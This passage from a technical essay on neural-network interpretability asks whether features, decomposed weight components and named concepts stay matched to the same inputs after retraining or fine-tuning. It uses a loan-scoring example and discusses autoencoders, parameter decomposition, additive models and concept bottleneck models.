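Mathematics gives a partial answer for the last hidden layer. Suppose two networks produce the same outputs for every input, and each calculates its outputs as a table of weights multiplied by its last hidden-unit values:

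W h(x) = W′ h′(x)

If different values of h′ always give different outputs, some matrix V undoes W′, so that VW′ leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying both sides by V gives

h′(x) = (VW) h(x)

The hidden-unit values in one network's last layer are therefore a fixed linear transformation of those in the other's. The condition fails for the two-unit loan network, because many combinations of h₁ and h₂ give the same score. It usually holds for language models, which have many more outputs than hidden units in the last layer.

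A linear map can rotate and stretch every feature's direction without changing which inputs activate the feature. To compare two networks, a researcher should therefore look at which inputs activate their features, or find the map before comparing directions. However, this argument applies only to networks with identical outputs, and separately trained networks only approximate one another. It also does not cover earlier layers.

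Early comparisons matched individual units. Li describes one study that paired units in two networks by how closely their activity was correlated. Some units had a single partner, while others corresponded only as a group. Kornblith and colleagues later introduced a measure for comparing entire layers. In *Git Re-Basin* (2023), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa reordered one network's units to align them with another's, so that the two networks could be merged. Paulo and Belrose used the same matching algorithm for their autoencoders.

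Reordering works if both networks have the same units in a different order, but it cannot undo a rotation, which mixes the units. In the example with three facts and two values, swapping the values cannot reverse a 30-degree rotation.

In the single-author preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that separately trained language models differ mainly by a rotation of their hidden-unit values. McCann compared nine versions of Pythia-70M trained with different seeds. An autoencoder trained on one version reconstructed another's hidden-unit values worse than predicting their average would have. After McCann used one batch of data to find the best rotation between the two versions, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance, nearly as much as on its own network. The rotations looked completely random, as if each training run had produced its own coordinates.

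If this is right, features can survive retraining from scratch even when no individual weight does, but using the old features requires having both networks and finding the rotation between them.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any correction, 98 per cent of features had a counterpart in the other network with a decoder cosine above 0.5. A random rotation in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M's layers should leave almost no direction close to where it started. Such matches could occur if the autoencoders shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that the public Gemma Scope autoencoders had all started from the same seed, and thought that another study's close matches between layers probably depended on this.

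Networks can also solve the same task by different methods. To add hours on a 12-hour clock, one network might represent each time as an angle and add the angles. Another might add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total is above 12. Only the second network needs a feature for totals above 12.

McCann found signs of such differences in small networks trained to track nested brackets. After aligning the networks, McCann used one to predict how much each component mattered in another. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were 0.52 to 0.69, far below the target of 0.99. McCann attributes this to rotation, but a pure rotation of the coordinates, with matching changes to the weights, would not alter the effect of removing an entire component. Unless the alignment paired the wrong components, the computation was probably also divided differently among the networks' components.

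Other comparisons find similarities on a larger scale. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared how strongly different kinds of text affected the parts of four small language models during training, each with a different seed. The overall patterns were very similar, but some details differed, and the paper studied only one model closely.

Networks can resemble each other before they have learned anything, because of their layout and the images they receive. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how much of the structure in one image network also appeared in others. The average score was 0.196 for 162 trained networks, compared with about 0.03 for random noise or the images' raw pixels. But untrained networks scored 0.223 when compared with one another.

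The similarities among trained networks were more informative. Their scores had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the networks predicted activity in a brain area involved in recognizing objects, compared with 0.06 for untrained networks. A study of whether features survive retraining should include untrained networks as a control, since some features might recur in any network of the same design.

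Researchers who compare circuits, the sets of components responsible for a particular behaviour, also need to check that their search method gives consistent results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier evidence that repeated searches can find quite different circuits even within the same network. Its own method repeats the search on many altered versions of the data. Over 40 runs for each of 100 types of image, pairs of circuits for the same type shared an average of 97 per cent of their combined components. Without a reliable search, a lender could mistake variation in the search for a change in the network.

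### Before and after fine-tuning

Features should be more likely to survive fine-tuning than retraining from scratch. The simplest check is to apply the old autoencoder to the updated network. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this with Gemma 3 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, after fine-tuning it separately on four tasks. According to the paper, any change in the autoencoder's output reflects a change in the network, because the autoencoder stays the same.

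This approach removes the autoencoder's seed as a cause of change, but the results can still be misleading. Suppose fine-tuning turns the three directions in the lender's network by 60 degrees. An applicant with only a past bankruptcy now has the values (0.5, 0.87). The old autoencoder would label these as a bankruptcy and a foreign address, because applicants with both used to have the same values. Yet the network still distinguishes the two facts as well as it did before. The old autoencoder also has no feature for anything the network learns during fine-tuning.

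A rise in reconstruction error can show that an autoencoder no longer fits. In this example the error would not rise, because the old features reproduce the new values perfectly. The lender could run a better test on known cases by checking whether the bankruptcy feature is still active for applicants who have been bankrupt and inactive for the others.

The same test works for probes, which are simple linear classifiers that detect a fact from hidden-unit values. An old probe can also fail after a rotation, but its creator already has labelled examples and can easily measure its accuracy on the updated network.

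Features can survive large changes to a network's weights, such as pruning, which sets many of them to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied the original autoencoders to pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B. Before pruning, the autoencoders left 1.1 per cent of the variance in the hidden-unit values unexplained. This rose only to 2.4 per cent after the Wanda method removed half the weights. Removing the half with the smallest values instead raised it to 7.7 per cent, and the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5.

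The results for the larger Gemma 2 2B were worse, partly because its autoencoder left 26.7 per cent of the variance unexplained even before pruning. After simple pruning removed half the weights, it left 53.3 per cent unexplained. Pruning is meant to preserve what a network already does, whereas fine-tuning on new data is often meant to change it. The success with Gemma 3 may therefore not extend to an update made after the relation between debt and default has changed.

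Researchers can instead train a new autoencoder on the updated network. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) trains separate autoencoders on the language model BERT before and after fine-tuning, each with 1,024 features for 768 hidden-unit values. The new autoencoder can represent new features, but differences between its features and the old one's may come from fine-tuning or from the autoencoders' random seeds. To separate these causes, the lender would also need a baseline of several autoencoders trained on the old network with different seeds.

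Training one autoencoder on both networks at once avoids the matching problem. Li notes that earlier work on image networks used this method, and that it aligns the features "by construction". However, it may represent two slightly different features as one.

Directions can also move during a single training run. McCann reports that rotations explain the differences between successive versions of the same network as well as those between seeds. These versions came from training on the original task, so a short round of fine-tuning may move the directions much less.

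### From features to input attributes

Even if a feature recurs in every network, researchers still have to connect it to the inputs, and they usually do this by labeling it with a short description. They show a language model texts that activate the feature and ask it to write the description. Another model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and researchers score the label by how accurate these predictions are.

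A feature can have a high-scoring label in one autoencoder and be missing from another. In one of Paulo and Belrose's examples, the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" described a feature well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The closest feature in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words.

Even an untrained network can produce features with convincing labels. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and some features received high scores, although most stable features disappeared. Labels are still some evidence, since in the trained network stable features had perfect scores 4.5 times as often as unstable ones. But a lender should not assume a feature is real because its label sounds sensible.

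Labels also describe text or images in words, which may not show how a feature depends on each input attribute. In networks with few inputs, researchers can measure this dependence directly. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied networks that solve physics equations and take only position x and time t as inputs. Earlier work had found that the weights of such networks looked like random numbers, with no visible trace of the physics.

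They calculated physical quantities from independent solutions and compared each with the activations of 512 features. The best match was x − 30t, the position relative to a moving wave, with a correlation of up to 0.95. A feature corresponded closely to a simple formula in the two inputs, even though this network's solution to the equation was almost entirely wrong.

To check that such matches were not due to chance, Patil and colleagues shuffled the values of each quantity across positions and times. All the real matches were far stronger than the shuffled ones. But shuffling turns a smooth quantity into noise, and two smooth quantities can be strongly correlated without being related, so comparing with other smooth formulas would be a stricter test.

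When they retrained the autoencoder with another seed, only 1 to 2 per cent of the features had a close match. They argue that this matters little because removing the best-matching features had stable effects across networks. The results they cite do not establish this. They report that the standard deviation between networks was below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the spreads listed with those results range from 0.11 to 0.33 and also include differences between physical quantities.

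A lender using this method could check after every update whether some feature still tracks the debt-to-income ratio. The lender would have to search for the feature again each time, because its position in the list and its direction might have changed.

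## Splitting the weights into interpretable components

Learned features describe the values that pass through a network, while the weights determine how those values are computed. Methods that interpret the weights themselves therefore pose the most direct challenge to the claim that weights cannot be stated in terms of the inputs. Instead of reading one weight at a time, these methods write the full list of weights as a sum of simpler lists, called components. They look for a sum in which the network needs only a few components to process any one input. If each component has a clear role, we can describe the weights by describing the components.

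### Factorizing a single layer

In the earlier example of three facts and two values, the layer that records the facts has this table of weights:

| | Past bankruptcy | Foreign address | Joint application |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second value | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Singular value decomposition (SVD), an older method, splits such a table into a sum of rank-one tables, in which every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Here, one valid SVD splits the table into its first row and its second row. The first part mixes all three facts, so it is no easier to interpret than the original table.

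Researchers have found interpretable structure with SVD and a related method, non-negative matrix factorization. But neither can find more parts than the table's rank, which is at most the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. A table with two rows therefore can't have a separate part for each of the three facts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) also object in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that SVD works on single layers, while a computation may run through several.

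Splitting the table by columns works better. Each of the three parts keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere, so the parts add up to the original table. For an applicant with only a past bankruptcy, the first part alone gives the correct values, because the other two columns are multiplied by zero. The split is easy to find here because each column belongs to a named fact, but in deeper layers a method has to discover it.

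### Three requirements

Braun and colleagues set out what a good split should look like in any network. Let θ be the full list of weights, f(x; θ) the network's output for input x, and P₁ to P_C the components, each a list as long as θ. The components should be:

1. **Faithful:** they add up to the original weights, so θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.
2. **Minimal:** for each input x, the sum of a few components, P(x), gives nearly the same output as the whole network, so f(x; P(x)) ≈ f(x; θ).
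3. **Simple:** each component involves as few layers as possible, and its tables have the lowest possible rank.

Without the third requirement, the whole network could count as a single component. Without the first, the components could form a different network that happens to give similar outputs.

A single weight can be divided among several components, and its shares can have opposite signs. For example, a weight of 2 might be the sum of 3 in one component and −1 in another. The unit to interpret is therefore the component rather than the individual weight.

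The third requirement depends on how the network is arranged in layers. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that a computation spread over several layers may count as more complex than the same computation in one. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore have different components if their layers are arranged differently.

### From attributions to random tests

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the network's output. It then keeps the k components with the largest estimates and adjusts them so that together they reproduce that output. Other terms in the training loss push the components to add up to the original weights and to have low rank.

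Braun and colleagues tested APD on very small networks where they knew what the components should be. One network compressed 40 inputs into 10 hidden values. APD found a component for each input's column of weights that pointed in almost the same direction as the column (an average cosine of 0.996) but was about 6 per cent too small. Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 hidden units. APD found a component for each function, but some components also contained part of a second one. When the 50 units were split across two layers, APD found components that spanned both layers, but they mixed functions more often.

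APD was impractical for larger networks because each component took up as much memory as the whole network. It also worked only for a narrow range of settings, including k, which nobody would know in advance for a real network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced SPD, a method that addressed these problems.

SPD splits each table of weights into rank-one parts, called subcomponents. A table of 768 by 3,072 weights has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one part needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. SPD can use more subcomponents than the table's rank, so it can separate overlapping features.

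SPD also replaces gradient estimates with a learned measure of causal importance. For each input, small auxiliary networks give every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, it may be on, off or anywhere in between, and the network must still give nearly the same output. A penalty on g pushes the method to mark as many subcomponents as possible as unneeded, so nobody has to choose k. In the example with three facts, the foreign address part can have an importance of 0 for anyone without a foreign address, because scaling it changes nothing.

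SPD recovered the known components in all of APD's test networks and in two harder ones. However, when a computation needs several subcomponents, researchers still have to group them. Bushnaq and colleagues could do this easily in the tests because they already knew the correct groups.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied an extended version of SPD to GPT-2, but only on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. One was active only for "Woods", and suppressing its direction made the model much less likely to answer "golf", with little effect on the basketball sentence.

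This shows that a small part of the weights can matter for one fact, but we can't tell from two sentences what else that part does. Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers so little of a network, training can create new computations from the unused parts, so they added further terms to the training to discourage this.

### Decomposing a whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split 24 tables of weights, leaving out those that convert tokens to numbers and back. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average token needed 205 of them.

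Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) tests more strictly whether subcomponents are unneeded. Random scalings seldom include the most damaging combination, so VPD also searches for harmful combinations and trains the decomposition to withstand them. A second new penalty discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated computations.

Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme case to explain why the test must be strict. Suppose someone made a separate component for every training example, designed only to reproduce the network's output on that example, and put the rest of the weights into one more component. The components would add up to the original weights, and each example would need only one. But they would be a lookup table and would not show how the network works. VPD's test rules this out, because switching on the components for other examples would disturb the output.

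To test the decomposition, they measured how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column below compares each result with the original model from earlier in its training.

| Subcomponents in use | Prediction error | Share of original training that gives the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
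| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An explanation based only on the needed subcomponents therefore describes a noticeably weaker model. Its error is 2.94, up from the original model's 2.71, and the original had already reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training.

The gap between the original and altered predictions was larger when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging combinations. They measured it by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents can change the output completely. They think much better robustness is possible, but they do not aim for perfect robustness, because a long enough search can exploit weak accidental effects that would almost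 never matter in practice.

VPD also relies on a separate network to predict which subcomponents an input needs. Its reported dimensions imply more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as in the model it helps to explain. People can inspect the subcomponents without this network, but it is hard to inspect how the network predicts which ones matter for a new sentence.

### From "princess" to "her"

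Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 0.586. The subcomponent with the largest positive effect on "her" is in the last attention layer, where the model combines information from different positions in the text. When they removed this subcomponent from the original model, the most likely next word became "his".

Working backwards, they found the following path:

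1. The input token "princess" activates a subcomponent in the first layer.
2. This feeds another first-layer subcomponent, which responds to female names and words about women, but also to some unrelated contexts.
3. A subcomponent in the last attention layer carries the information from the position of "princess" to the position of "lost".
4. The subcomponent with the largest effect on "her" then raises the probability of that word.

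A second path starts at "lost" and makes pronouns in general more likely. Together, the two paths have just six subcomponents, which raise the probability of "her" to 0.895 when everything else is turned off.

These six subcomponents do not fully explain the prediction. When the researchers searched for damaging ways to switch the other subcomponents partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A larger set of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of test. The short path is therefore a real part of the computation, but a complete account would have to include many subcomponents that suppress other words.

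Some of the account also applies to "The prince lost his crown", where 95 of the 150 subcomponents appeared again at the same positions, including those that detect the verb. The part that carries information about women did not appear. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only six subcomponents selected for the prince sentence, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to male pronouns.

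This interprets weights in terms of named inputs across several layers. But the strengths of the connections come from gradients, so they apply to one sentence and could be different in another. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that the model's output can't be calculated from the traced connections alone, because the connections summarize each nonlinear interaction as a single number.

The researchers also tested their interpretation of one subcomponent by editing the weights. This subcomponent was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the direction it adds to the model's hidden values so that it would favour the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning with 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers say they deliberately chose an easy case. Still, the edit shows that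 researchers can use a description of part of the weights to correctly predict the effect of changing it.

### Repeated decompositions of one network

If a network had only one good set of components, repeating the decomposition with another seed should give the same set. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their language model by matching each subcomponent in one run with the most similar one in another and averaging the cosine similarities. A rank-one subcomponent has an input direction, which determines what activates it, and an output direction, which it adds to the next values. The average similarity was 0.52 for input directions and 0.48 for output directions, compared with about 0.13 for both before training.

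For complete subcomponents, the average was only 0.28. It is lower because the cosine between two rank-one tables is the product of the cosines of their input and output directions, so two subcomponents with cosines of 0.9 on both sides would score 0.81. The runs agreed much more than they would by chance, but a typical subcomponent had no close counterpart. The average does not show whether a few subcomponents matched almost perfectly or most matched loosely.

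Transcoders, separate models trained to imitate a layer's computation with sparse features, did better than VPD when trained in the usual way. Their average similarity was 0.81 for the standard type and 0.61 for a type that spans layers. When the researchers trained them to reproduce the model's final output, as VPD does, the averages fell to 0.44 and 0.35. Much of VPD's disadvantage may therefore come from what it is trained to reproduce.

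The number of subcomponents was more consistent than their directions. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times the usual number, the decomposition always used about 6,500 to 7,000, counted slightly differently from before. Transcoders used more features whenever more were available. Only 2.7 per cent of subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 per cent in the equivalent test on a standard transcoder. The researchers take this as evidence that VPD does not split one mechanism into many. But subcomponents from different VPD runs generally had low similarity, so the 2.7 per cent figure could be low partly because some subcomponents had no match at all.

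Even when a function determines a network's weights up to order and scale, there may be several ways to split those weights. Suppose a layer passes on two values unchanged. Its table of weights can be split in either of these ways:

| Split | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) |

Each pair of brackets is a row. In both splits, the parts have rank one and add up to the same table. If every input needs both parts, the three requirements give no reason to prefer either split. The cosine between any part of A and any part of B is 0.5, even though both splits describe the same network.

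Grouping parts that are always needed together would remove this ambiguity, since their sum is the same in both splits. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped subcomponents that tended to be needed together, but the average similarity between runs was still only 0.32. They had not carefully tuned the grouping, so it may have missed some groups. The runs may also have found different solutions for other reasons. They suggest that a network could have a range of equally faithful decompositions, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds.

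### After retraining or fine-tuning

None of the experiments described above compares a network's components before and after further training, so they provide no direct evidence on whether components recur after retraining or fine-tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues mention fine-tuning only as future work, proposing to decompose the difference between the old and new weights or to describe each training update by the subcomponents it strengthens, weakens or modifies.

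For fine-tuning, this has an advantage over applying an old autoencoder to the new network, because the old components and the difference always add up exactly to the new weights, so nothing the network has learned is left out. But the old components may no longer have the same roles. One might now do nothing, or the difference might cancel part of its effect.

A component's weights can also change a lot while its role stays the same. If fine-tuning rotates the lender's three directions by 60 degrees, as in the earlier example, each column changes by an amount as large as the column itself. The cosine between the old and new bankruptcy components is only 0.5, but the new component still responds only to bankruptcy. The match is easy to see in this layer because its inputs are named facts. In a deeper layer, the inputs are hidden values that may also have rotated, so a researcher would have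 to find the rotation before comparing components.

After retraining from scratch, the researcher would also have to align the two networks' hidden units and, as with autoencoders, decompose the old network several times to get a baseline. VPD's subcomponents had an average similarity of 0.28 between runs on the same weights, so a similar figure between the old and new networks would not show that retraining had changed the components.

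## Models built to keep a fixed tie to named inputs

Weights, features and components are hard to match after retraining because ordinary training does not tie anything inside the network to a named quantity. Some researchers therefore restrict the model before training, so that a particular part of it corresponds to the same named quantity in every training run. A linear score already has this property, since its first coefficient always belongs to income. The designs in this section try to preserve this property in more flexible models.

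### One curve per attribute

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give each attribute its own small network and add up the outputs. For the lender, that means

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt)

Each network has only one input, so anyone can plot its output as a curve. Suppose that, with income and debt in units of $10,000, the income curve f₁ rises by 1 per unit up to an income of 5 and is flat after that. The debt curve f₂ falls by 0.5 per unit up to a debt of 2, then by 2 per unit. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3 scores 4 − 3 = 1. Paying off one unit of debt would add 2 points for this applicant and for anyone else with a debt of 3, whatever their income.

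Retraining can change every weight in the debt network and the curve itself, but the curve will still show how many points the score gains or loses at each level of debt. Debt is tied to the curve instead of a single weight, so reordering or rescaling the hidden units doesn't change what the curve represents.

The offset and scale of each curve still need a convention. Adding 1 to the income curve and subtracting 1 from the debt curve leaves every score the same, so the lender should centre each curve, for instance by making it average zero over past applicants. Some versions also multiply each curve by a weight wᵢ. According to *Discovering interpretable elastoplasticity models via the neural polynomial method enabled symbolic regressions* (2023), these weights can rank the attributes by importance. That works only if the curves are on a common scale, because doubling wᵢ and halving its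 curve leaves every score the same.

Agarwal and colleagues found their models more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best existing additive models. But an additive model cannot represent every relationship. The two-unit loan network from earlier, max(0, income − debt) + max(0, income + debt − 2), gives these scores:

| | No debt | Debt of 1 |
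|---|---|---|
| Income of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Income of 2 | 2 | 2 |

One unit of debt lowers the score by 1 in the first row and has no effect in the second. In an additive model, the effect is f₂(1) − f₂(0) in both rows, so no pair of curves can reproduce the table. The closest fit by squared error lowers the score by 0.5 in both rows and is off by 0.25 on all four scores.

A third term that depends on both attributes solves the problem:

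score = income − debt + (income − 1) × debt

This matches all four scores. But so does

score = income − 2 × debt + income × debt

which is the same formula with the brackets multiplied out. The term for debt alone is −debt in one version and −2 × debt in the other, so the lender needs another convention before it can compare that term between years.

Interaction terms also become numerous, since 35 attributes form 595 pairs and each pair needs its own two-input network. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes training as intractable when there are many attributes, and adds a layer that learns which attributes to keep. The resulting models performed as well as or better than leading additive models. However, if two attributes are nearly interchangeable, the layer might keep one in this year's model and the other in next year's.

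*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) instead gives each attribute several small networks, called experts, and uses a gate to combine their outputs according to the context. For the table above, one debt expert could have a slope of −1 and another a slope of 0, with income determining which one applies. The model still adds up one output per attribute, but debt no longer has a single curve, and a reader must also understand the gate.

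### Coefficients that vary slowly

Self-explaining networks keep the form of a linear model and let its coefficients depend on the input. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the basic version is

f(x) = θ₁(x) × x₁ + θ₂(x) × x₂ + …

where a neural network calculates the coefficients θ(x) for each applicant. Without further restrictions, this is no easier to interpret than any other network. For example, the score income − debt can have a coefficient of 0 for income and (income − debt)/debt for debt. At an income of 3 and a debt of 1, these coefficients are 0 and 2. They give the correct score of 2, but they suggest that income is irrelevant and that debt helps.

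Training therefore includes a penalty on the distance between the coefficients and the actual slopes of the score:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

The slopes here are 1 and −1, so the penalty is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. It would be zero if the coefficients were also 1 and −1. A setting λ determines how strongly training enforces the penalty, and stronger enforcement may reduce accuracy. The paper reports about the same accuracy as ordinary networks on its datasets, which included handwritten digits and criminal risk scores.

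In the paper, coefficients are called stable if similar inputs get similar coefficients. Stability across retraining is a separate property. For the two income records that always match, the coefficients c and 1 − c are the same for every applicant and equal the slopes exactly. The penalty is therefore zero for any c, so it does not favor the same c when the model is retrained next year.

For images, the paper replaces the pixels xᵢ with a few learned concepts and illustrates each one with the training examples that activate it most. In one digit classifier, the third concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. But a person worked this out after training, and nothing would make the third concept represent them in the next network.

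### Named concepts between input and output

Developers of a concept bottleneck model name its concepts before training it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes the model as an encoder that predicts a list of labelled concepts from the input, followed by a classifier that predicts the outcome from those concepts. A lender that reads bank statements could label past statements for "regular salary" and "missed rent", then require the model to base its decisions on those two predictions. If the classifier is linear, each coefficient corresponds to a named concept, even though the individual transactions mean little on their own.

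This tie is weaker than it looks because a predicted concept can carry information beyond what its name describes, a problem researchers call leakage. Leakage usually arises when the classifier receives soft concepts, such as a probability of 0.9 for "missed rent", instead of a yes or no.

Suppose half the applicants who missed rent later default on their loans. The encoder gives a score of 0.9 to those who will default and 0.7 to those who won't, perhaps because it has picked up their age from the statements. Both scores are above the threshold of 0.5, so the encoder correctly labels all of these applicants as having missed rent. But the classifier can use the difference between the scores to predict exactly who will default, and a report would attribute these predictions to "missed rent".

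*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the outcome y, c is the yes-or-no concept, and ĉ is the soft one. Among the applicants who missed rent, the uncertainty is one bit given only the yes-or-no label and zero given the soft score too, so the leakage is one bit.

Leakage can occur even when the encoder is trained without information about the outcome. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports leakage even when the encoder had finished training before the classifier started, and even when the concepts were irrelevant to the task. A soft score shows how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Several such scores act like coordinates, which may locate an input well enough to predict something unrelated to the concepts.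 *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a demonstration of leakage on handwritten digits, with concept labels designed to be useless for predicting the target.

Leakage can improve predictions, so poor accuracy is not a reliable sign of it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage using the concepts that should be least useful. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the outcome, then predicts the outcome from only the weakest few. If the model's values for those concepts predict the outcome better than the true labels do, they must contain extra information. The test repeats this comparison, adding one concept at a time, and averages the differences in performance.

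Yes-or-no concepts would stop the leak in the example, because 0.9 and 0.7 would both become "yes". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc fix. It adds that a popular alternative, which represents each concept with a list of numbers to improve accuracy, tends to leak more. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that accuracy can drop substantially if a model has to rely on the bottleneck alone, so some designs let information bypass it.

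Retraining can change what leaks, because the concept labels don't determine it. This year's "missed rent" score could carry information about age and next year's about neighbourhood, even if both models label every statement correctly. The coefficient would have the same name in both years but a different effect on applicants. A lender could check for this by repeating the leakage test after every update.

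### A language model with a fixed vocabulary

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the bottleneck idea to a much larger language model, Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion weights. Their team at the company Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens.

The team built the concept library before training the model. Another language model tagged passages from 6.6 million documents, and the team grouped the tags into 33,732 named concepts. To check that the concepts were meaningful, they showed people only the most typical words for each of 100 concepts. In 55 per cent of responses, people said the words formed a recognizable concept. For 34 of these concepts, people rated the library's names a better fit than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5).

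Steerling-8B also has 101,196 unnamed concepts, which it learns without labels. Just before the output, the model splits its hidden values into three parts, so the score for each possible next token is

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each named concept has an activation, which measures how present it is, and a direction, which determines the tokens it makes more likely. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any score.

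The sum would be exact even if every name were wrong, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Madsen and colleagues therefore also report the share of the output that comes from concepts, which is 87.6 per cent before instruction tuning. This share counts named and unnamed concepts together. If named concepts contributed 1 point to a token's score, unnamed concepts 6 and the residual 1, the share would be 87.5 per cent, but only an eighth of the score would come from named concepts.

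The model also has a built-in way to represent a missing word, because it is trained to fill in masked tokens and the mask appears at every position during training. Madsen and colleagues measure how much a word in the prompt matters by using integrated gradients along a path from the mask to the actual word. This avoids an arbitrary baseline, such as a row of zeros that never appears in training. However, training covers only the two ends of that path, since each word is either masked or present, never a blend.

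### What the concepts cost

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8 per cent, ranging from 48.2 to 67.3, but they had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, while five comparison models averaged 45.4. The models also differ in their data and design, so the gaps do not measure how much the concepts lower the scores.

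A better test compares models with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues trained both kinds, with main networks of about 9 million to 5.7 billion weights, and concluded that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computation. They describe the range as three orders of magnitude, but the training budgets they list for this comparison span a factor of about 17 for ordinary models and 31 for models with concepts. Steerling-8B used almost 250 times as much computation as the largest of these budgets, and it has no counterpart without the module. The loss in performance from adding the module at that size is therefore an extrapolation, and the loss in a frontier model is even more uncertain.

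The team kept the residual because a stricter bottleneck performed worse. When they removed the residual from a smaller model, its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at 31 per cent instead of 36.

### Does a shared interface survive retraining?

Madsen and colleagues argue that their design reduces the problem of equally good models having conflicting explanations. Two training runs will produce different weights, but both models will have the same list of concepts, representation of a missing word and method of adding up contributions. In their view, people can therefore interpret each trained model through the same interface.

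This is an advantage over comparing autoencoder features. To find out whether "consumer credit" matters more after retraining, one can look up the same entry in both models, without matching features or finding a rotation. But having the same named entries in both models does not determine their values.

Suppose "consumer credit" and "personal loans" nearly always occur in the same passages. In one model, they add 2 and 0.5 points to the score for the word "repay". In another, they add 0.5 and 2. Both models give the word the same score, and both explanations are exact, but the concept that contributes most differs between them. The same problem arose with the lender's two income records. The labels train the activations to show when a concept is present, but they don't specify how much the concept should contribute to a word's score.

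Because the unnamed concepts have no labels, unnamed concept 5,000 in one training run need not resemble unnamed concept 5,000 in the next. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the named concepts can also leak. In their example, a concept named "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Its measured effect on the output would be correct, but its name would describe only part of the information it carries.

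One of their experiments shows that a fixed library is not enough to give the concepts their intended meanings. During training, they sometimes replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels. When they kept doing this half the time, a language model rated the match between each concept's name and the words the concept favoured at about 3.7 out of 5 on average. When they phased the labels out completely, the rating levelled off near 2.6. Both versions used the same library and performed about equally well on benchmarks.

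The closest they come to measuring stability is to follow one model through further training on new data:

| Measure | After pretraining | After further training on code and mathematics | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output from concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between concepts and their names (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

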